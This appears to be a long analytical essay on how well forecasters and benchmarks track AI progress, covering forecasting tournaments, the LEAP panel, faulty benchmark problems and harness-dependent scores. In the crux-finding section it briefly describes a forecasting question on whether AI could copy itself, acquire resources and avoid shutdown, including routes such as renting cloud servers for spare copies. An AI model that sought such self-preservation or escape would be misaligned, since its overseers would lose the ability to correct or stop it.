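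The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with dates from the next few years to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
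| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and an observer who began equally confident in both groups would end up 98% confident in the experts. But the results all depend on progress in the same kind of system. Treating them as a single result with the average probabilities would leave the observer only 72% confident in the experts. The true weight of the evidence is somewhere between these two estimates.

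Yet across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

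Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

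This is weaker evidence about timelines than it may seem. The long-run questions were about existential risks, and someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting a disaster. The accuracy scores also include forecasts about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI. A comparison limited to AI questions would be more relevant, but it would rest on only a few results.

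Some questions that resolve in 2030 relate more closely to AI timelines, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, an observer who initially thought each group equally likely to be right would become 90% confident in the experts. If he doesn't, which both groups considered far more likely, the observer would become only 52% confident in the superforecasters.

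### Looking for questions that would change minds

The institute next asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for better questions together. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were very worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Participants tried to understand each other's arguments and find cruxes, which were questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

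The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

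To compare possible cruxes, the researchers calculate how much each answer would be expected to reduce a person's uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because their weighted average is her present estimate:

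0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The size of each change comes from a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a change from p to q it is

D = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This gives 0.178 bits for the fall to 6.2% and 0.008 for the rise to 29.7%. The value of the question is the average, weighted by how likely each answer is:

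0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.042 bits

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty, which is 0.811 bits at a probability of 25%. The question is therefore worth about 5% as much as knowing for certain. That score is low, even though the answer would move her estimate by 7.5 percentage points on average, yet it was among the better results. For at least half the people in each group, the best question they found was worth 5% to 10% or more.

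One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Even this question had unclear resolution criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant renting servers from several cloud companies to hold spare copies, or breaking into secured computing centres, which would be far harder.

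The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects among the weak cruxes. Most timeline forecasters try to test these subjects. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen once AI was very capable.

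The institute suspects that no single question could close such a wide gap. If a sceptic thought there was a good chance of soon seeing something that would greatly raise her estimate, her estimate should already be higher. At 0.12%, she can expect at most a 1.2% chance of learning something that would raise it to 10%. But this limits only what she expects to learn, and if the worried group is right, the sceptics may see evidence that they now consider very unlikely. The institute has suggested looking for such events too, although they score badly under its formula.

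### Conditional trees

The institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually, for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would greatly raise the estimate. The result is a tree in which each branch has its own probability. In a later survey, superforecasters put the risk at 0.94% on average, but at 6.2% if cheap extinction-level pathogens become feasible by 2030 and AI accidentally kills more than a million people by 2050.

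The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters made quick estimates to help choose 13 for closer study. The superforecasters later compared the new questions with popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The new questions resolving by 2030 were about nine times as informative on average. The table shows the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that an answer would remove, calculated as before.

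| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, housing or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

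The last two rows come from the forecasting sites, and the final one is a timeline question. The experts would learn a fair amount about the risk from its answer, while the superforecasters would learn almost nothing. This fits the adversarial collaboration's finding that sceptics don't regard capable AI as dangerous in itself.

These scores are uncertain because only four or five experts rated each question, and the top score in the first row depends heavily on one person's strong opinion. To check how they had chosen the 13, the researchers included two questions picked at random from those that had ranked poorly at first. One of them, about AI making purchases on its own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

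Shared questions may also miss part of a disagreement. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a question that is central for one person may hardly matter to another. Timeline forecasters could still use McCaslin and colleagues' method. They could take "Will AGI exist by 2040?" as the long-run question and each say how a benchmark score or a revenue figure would change their answer.

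### LEAP: following the same people

Sarma and colleagues say the lack of resolved forecasts is one of the field's main weaknesses and suggest more tournaments on intermediate milestones. The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), will produce many such forecasts. It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public over three years.

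The organisers survey the same people repeatedly, so they can see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists rated that impact on a scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half.

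In the spring survey (20 April to 11 May), the organisers also asked about AGI. They defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

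The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including it lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 to 40% and moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s.

The question also asks about the panel's future opinion, and the organisers had already misreported answers to a question of this type. In an earlier survey, they described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. They reported the answers as probabilities, but an expert who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that most will choose something else. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers, including titotal, pointed out the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

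One AI model has already beaten the panel's 2026 forecast for a programming benchmark and matched its 2030 forecast. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader noted that the test had only 15 hard problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 2026 forecast amounted to about two problems, so they missed by three. They clearly underestimated progress, but by less than the four-year gap suggests.

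The other forecast was about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the spring survey began. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts also put the date for an eight-hour horizon at 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026 requires a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Reaching eight hours by the end of 2030 would then require a doubling only about every three years. If the seven-month pace continued, AI would reach eight hours by about September 2027. Medians from separate questions need not fit together, but the experts seem to have continued the trend for a few months and then expected it to slow sharply. Their near-term forecast could turn out roughly right without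 supporting the slowdown that their 2030 date assumes.

The superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. A result in 2027 could show which group better understood METR's measurements, but it would do little to show whose AGI forecast is better, because the two groups give almost the same date. In the XPT, by contrast, Rosenberg and colleagues say that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction, although the benchmark results show that they did not always agree on short-term questions. Questions that can be resolved soon are usually about things researchers already measure, and people with very different views of the future can extend the same trend.

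Individuals on the panel differ much more than the group medians do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The institute plans to identify the people who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and examine their beliefs about other topics. That comparison would reveal more about timelines if, before the results came in, panelists also recorded how their date for AGI would change if AI became able to complete eight-hour tasks in 2027 or still could not by 2030.

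## What benchmark results can show about timelines

Two of the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, turned out to contain many faulty problems. This supports the objection that benchmarks are poor tests of a timeline forecast, because a score may misrepresent what AI can do. Even if the scores are accurate, critics can object that they come from tidy exercises and so don't show how soon AI will do most real work.

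### Correct answers that fail

In SWE-bench Verified, an AI receives a description of a real software bug and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its repair passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older collection and kept 500.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the slowdown came from the models' limits or from faults in the problems. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem description left out. For instance, one set of tests required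 a function with a particular name, so a working repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for extra features that the description never mentioned.

The benchmark has 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the total. If no AI could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. That is lower than the 85% AI 2027 predicted for mid-2025 and the 88% the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey predicted for the end of that year. But the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, so the faulty problems explain at most part of AI 2027's error.

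The ceiling is not firm either. Epoch AI found that models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. OpenAI suggests that one possible reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which named a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID to do so.

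Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, probably by different amounts for different models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated SWE-bench Verified's error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that errors explained why scores had stalled near 80%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%.

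If all those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73%. Some of them had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, but these made up only 4% to 9% of the benchmark. The best model must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made it fail, perhaps by guessing what the tests required. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, since its models compete on them, but it published examples that outsiders can check.

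### Fourteen months from 5% to saturation

FrontierMath contained many errors, even though mathematics should be easier to score because each problem has a definite answer that a computer can compare with the model's. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

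Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, but the score probably understated the models' ability, since a model got no credit for solving a problem correctly if the official answer was wrong. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports the organization's October 2025 estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Errors in the official answers may explain part of that apparent limit.

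Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. It had 50 problems before the correction and has 43 now. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

| System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
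| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | corrected |

The largest jump, from 38% to about 75%, coincides with a change in the problem set, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% represents 18 correct answers. If those were all on the 31 unchanged problems, it had already solved nearly 60% of them. More than half the jump could therefore come from the changes to the problem set.

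With so few problems, chance also affects scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* notes that Epoch AI had to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website.

Another worry is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

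None of this changes the direction of the trend. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a 13-point gap on the same corrected problems, which is a real difference unless it is due to chance. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

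FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted fourteen months. By comparison, scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark, rose from about 43% to 86% in roughly three years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Early in 2026, their review for RAND recommended FrontierMath as an example of a test designed to take far longer to saturate than conventional benchmarks. A forecaster who had chosen a Tier 4 score in 2025 as a milestone for 2028 would now need a new milestone, and scores on a new benchmark don't continue the old series.

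Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one convenient feature of the old ones: being text-only, short, easy to grade, or within the ability of human experts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives up the last of these. It consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check, without help and for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems tested solved none.

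The same model scored 98% on research-level problems with known answers and 3% on open ones in the same month. These scores somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the test excluded conjectures that AI had already settled and a larger budget might have produced more proofs. Still, someone who had treated Tier 4 as a stand-in for mathematical research would have expected many more than two proofs.

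### One model, two scores

A result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees and remembers. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments by acting in them. OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9% for its new model, Astra, in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score came from a specialised harness that rival developers cannot use. With the benchmark's neutral standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

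Suppose a forecaster had predicted that an AI would score at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. The prediction is true with one harness and false with the other. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the specialised one better shows what OpenAI can get out of its own model. The forecaster has to choose between them before the result is known, but few forecasters mention harnesses in their benchmark predictions.

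The model can vary too. Sarma and colleagues recall that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and entered it on a popular leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one the company released.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the first AGI. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 said Astra's score on the benchmark could not prove this, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world. Their objection would apply even to a score of 100%, whatever harness was used.

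### From scores to useful work

METR has tested usefulness more directly, in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. It randomly chose which tasks they could use early-2025 AI tools on. Without randomisation, developers might use AI only for the tasks that suit it, which would make the tools look more helpful than they are.

Sarma and colleagues report that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, and the developers thought it had taken 48, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic staff who reported a median twofold gain in coding had misjudged it by the same factor, their true gain would have been about 33%. Nobody has shown that they did, and they had newer tools, but a survey can't detect this kind of error the way a trial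 can.

The result is weaker evidence about AI in late 2026. The tools are now well out of date, and the developers may have lost time learning to use them, as Sarma and colleagues suggest. Sarma and colleagues also point out that most productivity studies describe outdated tools, because companies replace a tool before researchers finish measuring it.

Results also vary by task. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did substantially worse than they would have without it. An average score would hide both effects, and a worker who cannot tell which tasks the model can handle may gain nothing overall.

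National statistics are even harder to interpret. A study of Danish workers found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. This could mean that AI was not very useful, or that companies need years to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long timelines can therefore both cite the study as support.

Use of AI in real research may be a more sensitive measure. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematicians may also have become more willing to admit using AI, so use probably rose less than acknowledgements did. But this figure is harder to game than a benchmark, because nobody optimises models to be acknowledged in other people's papers.

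### Lifland and Erdil: same scores, different dates

According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree about how good a guide benchmarks are to human-level AI. Suppose both expect AI to reach the top score on every benchmark of AI research by the end of 2027. Lifland's median forecast for AGI when *AI 2027* came out was 2031, about four years after those scores. Erdil gives even odds that all remote work will be automated by 2045, eighteen years after them. These are different events, so the disagreement about benchmarks can't account for the whole gap between the dates. If AI reaches the scores on time, both men will have predicted them correctly and neither will have a reason to change his date. If it reaches them two years late, both might add two years to their dates, which would leave the dates as far apart as before.

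The tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, are self-contained, give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and results that take weeks to interpret. Epoch AI considers the benchmark useful but says a good score does not imply that AI could take over AI research. Forecasters could therefore disagree about how long after a top score that would happen. One who thinks AI will soon learn to handle the messier conditions of real research would add a few years, while one who thinks those conditions account for most of the difficulty would add decades.

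Three kinds of measurement could separate these views.

| Measurement | If high scores soon lead to useful work | If they don't | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised productivity trials | Large gains on ordinary projects soon after scores rise | Small or uneven gains despite top scores | Tools are out of date by publication |
| Revenue of AI companies | Growth continues as AI takes over whole jobs | Growth slows once people have bought help with easy tasks | Customers may pay for promise as well as results |
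| AI research without human help | The share of projects that AI completes alone rises quickly | People still have to choose problems and judge results | Companies hold most of the data |

Revenue so far fits the first view better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely support him, except possibly for revenue, which grew faster than expected.

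The growth rate matters more than the present total. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept growing 4.8-fold every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach $10 trillion, somewhat less than a tenth of the world's annual output, in the autumn of 2029. If it only doubled each year, it would reach that level in 2034. Two or three more years of data could show which rate is closer to the truth, long before 2045. But revenue could also rise because hundreds of millions of people pay a little for help with small tasks, which would be consistent with long timelines.

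AI's ability to do research without human help is more relevant to Lifland's forecast, since he expects AI to speed up its own development. But Sarma and colleagues warn against reading too much into the share of work that AI does. If new ideas are getting harder to find, companies may have to automate more and more research just to keep progress at its present speed. A useful measurement would therefore include the pace of progress as well as the share of tasks that AI does.

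The AI Futures Project already follows productivity studies and revenue for this reason. Lifland and Erdil could sharpen the comparison by each predicting the result of a given trial. Nobody has published such a pair of predictions from them. Suppose Lifland gave a 70% chance to a trial finding that AI at least doubled the speed of research, and Erdil gave 15%. If the trial did find this, an observer who had thought their views equally likely would now give Lifland's an 82% chance of being right.

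### The RAND review

Sarma and colleagues propose ways to make such tests routine. Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of their review, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text.

A proposed remedy for the lack of resolved forecasts is to hold frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and record who does well. An American intelligence agency's tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that such records can be used to identify people and methods much more accurate than the rest.

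Forecasts about AI may become more accurate with practice. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues also point out that someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still be poor at forecasting AGI.

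Sarma and colleagues also want independent teams to rerun influential models, look for coding errors, try other assumptions and build competing models. titotal's work on AI 2027 was a review of this kind, but it depended on one volunteer's interest. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting with climate modelling, in which many groups have spent decades testing one another's work.

Their text repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, ten years after Grace traced that comparison to a misread spreadsheet column. The error doesn't affect their proposals, and people made and repeated it long before language models could. But it shows how long a mistake can persist when writers cite a result without rechecking the data.

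The third proposal is that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans. The triggers the review suggests include AI completing software projects that last several weeks and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The review also recommends different evidence for different policies. Security agencies should respond as soon as a test shows that an AI has a dangerous ability, even before its release. Employment policy can wait for changes in jobs and wages, provided the government has already prepared its response.

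The 50% trigger is no easier to test than Crox's forecasts about automated research tasks, because the review doesn't say how to count research or what "substantially" means. The review is also cautious about automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that its makers expected to last, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The trigger only requires officials to reexamine their assumptions. With a clear counting rule, even this modest requirement would prevent them from moving the threshold after AI had crossed it.

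### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

Forecasters can answer the critics of benchmarks by pointing out that a flawed test still provides some evidence, whereas waiting provides none until the forecast date. In the first section's example, where the short view gave a benchmark result a 60% chance and the long view gave it 20%, a success moved an undecided reader from 50% to 75% on the short view. Now suppose that faulty problems or the wrong harness reverse the reported result one time in five. The short view then gives a reported success a 56% chance and the long view gives it 32%:

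0.56 / (0.56 + 0.32) = 64%

The error removes almost half of what the reader could have learned from the test, but a reader at 64% is still better informed than one at 50%. Three successful tests of that quality with unrelated errors would take the reader to 84%.

Errors in different benchmarks are often related. If several benchmarks draw on public code that every model saw in training, their scores may all be too high, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind helps little. Someone who already has ten benchmark scores would learn more from a trial with real developers or a count of completed research projects.

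Audits strengthen the case for testable near-term predictions, because people can correct old results. OpenAI notes that AI now makes benchmark errors easier to find. Epoch AI published a corrected FrontierMath within about a month of its first warning, so forecasters can reconsider earlier predictions using the new scores. But someone who finds out in 2045 that a forecast was wrong can no longer use the correction to prepare.

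The AI Futures Project does not expect its own tests to provide certainty quickly. In February it guessed that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. Sarma and colleagues add that people who need years to build safeguards can't wait for that confidence, because on the shortest timelines the evidence may arrive at almost the same time as the event.
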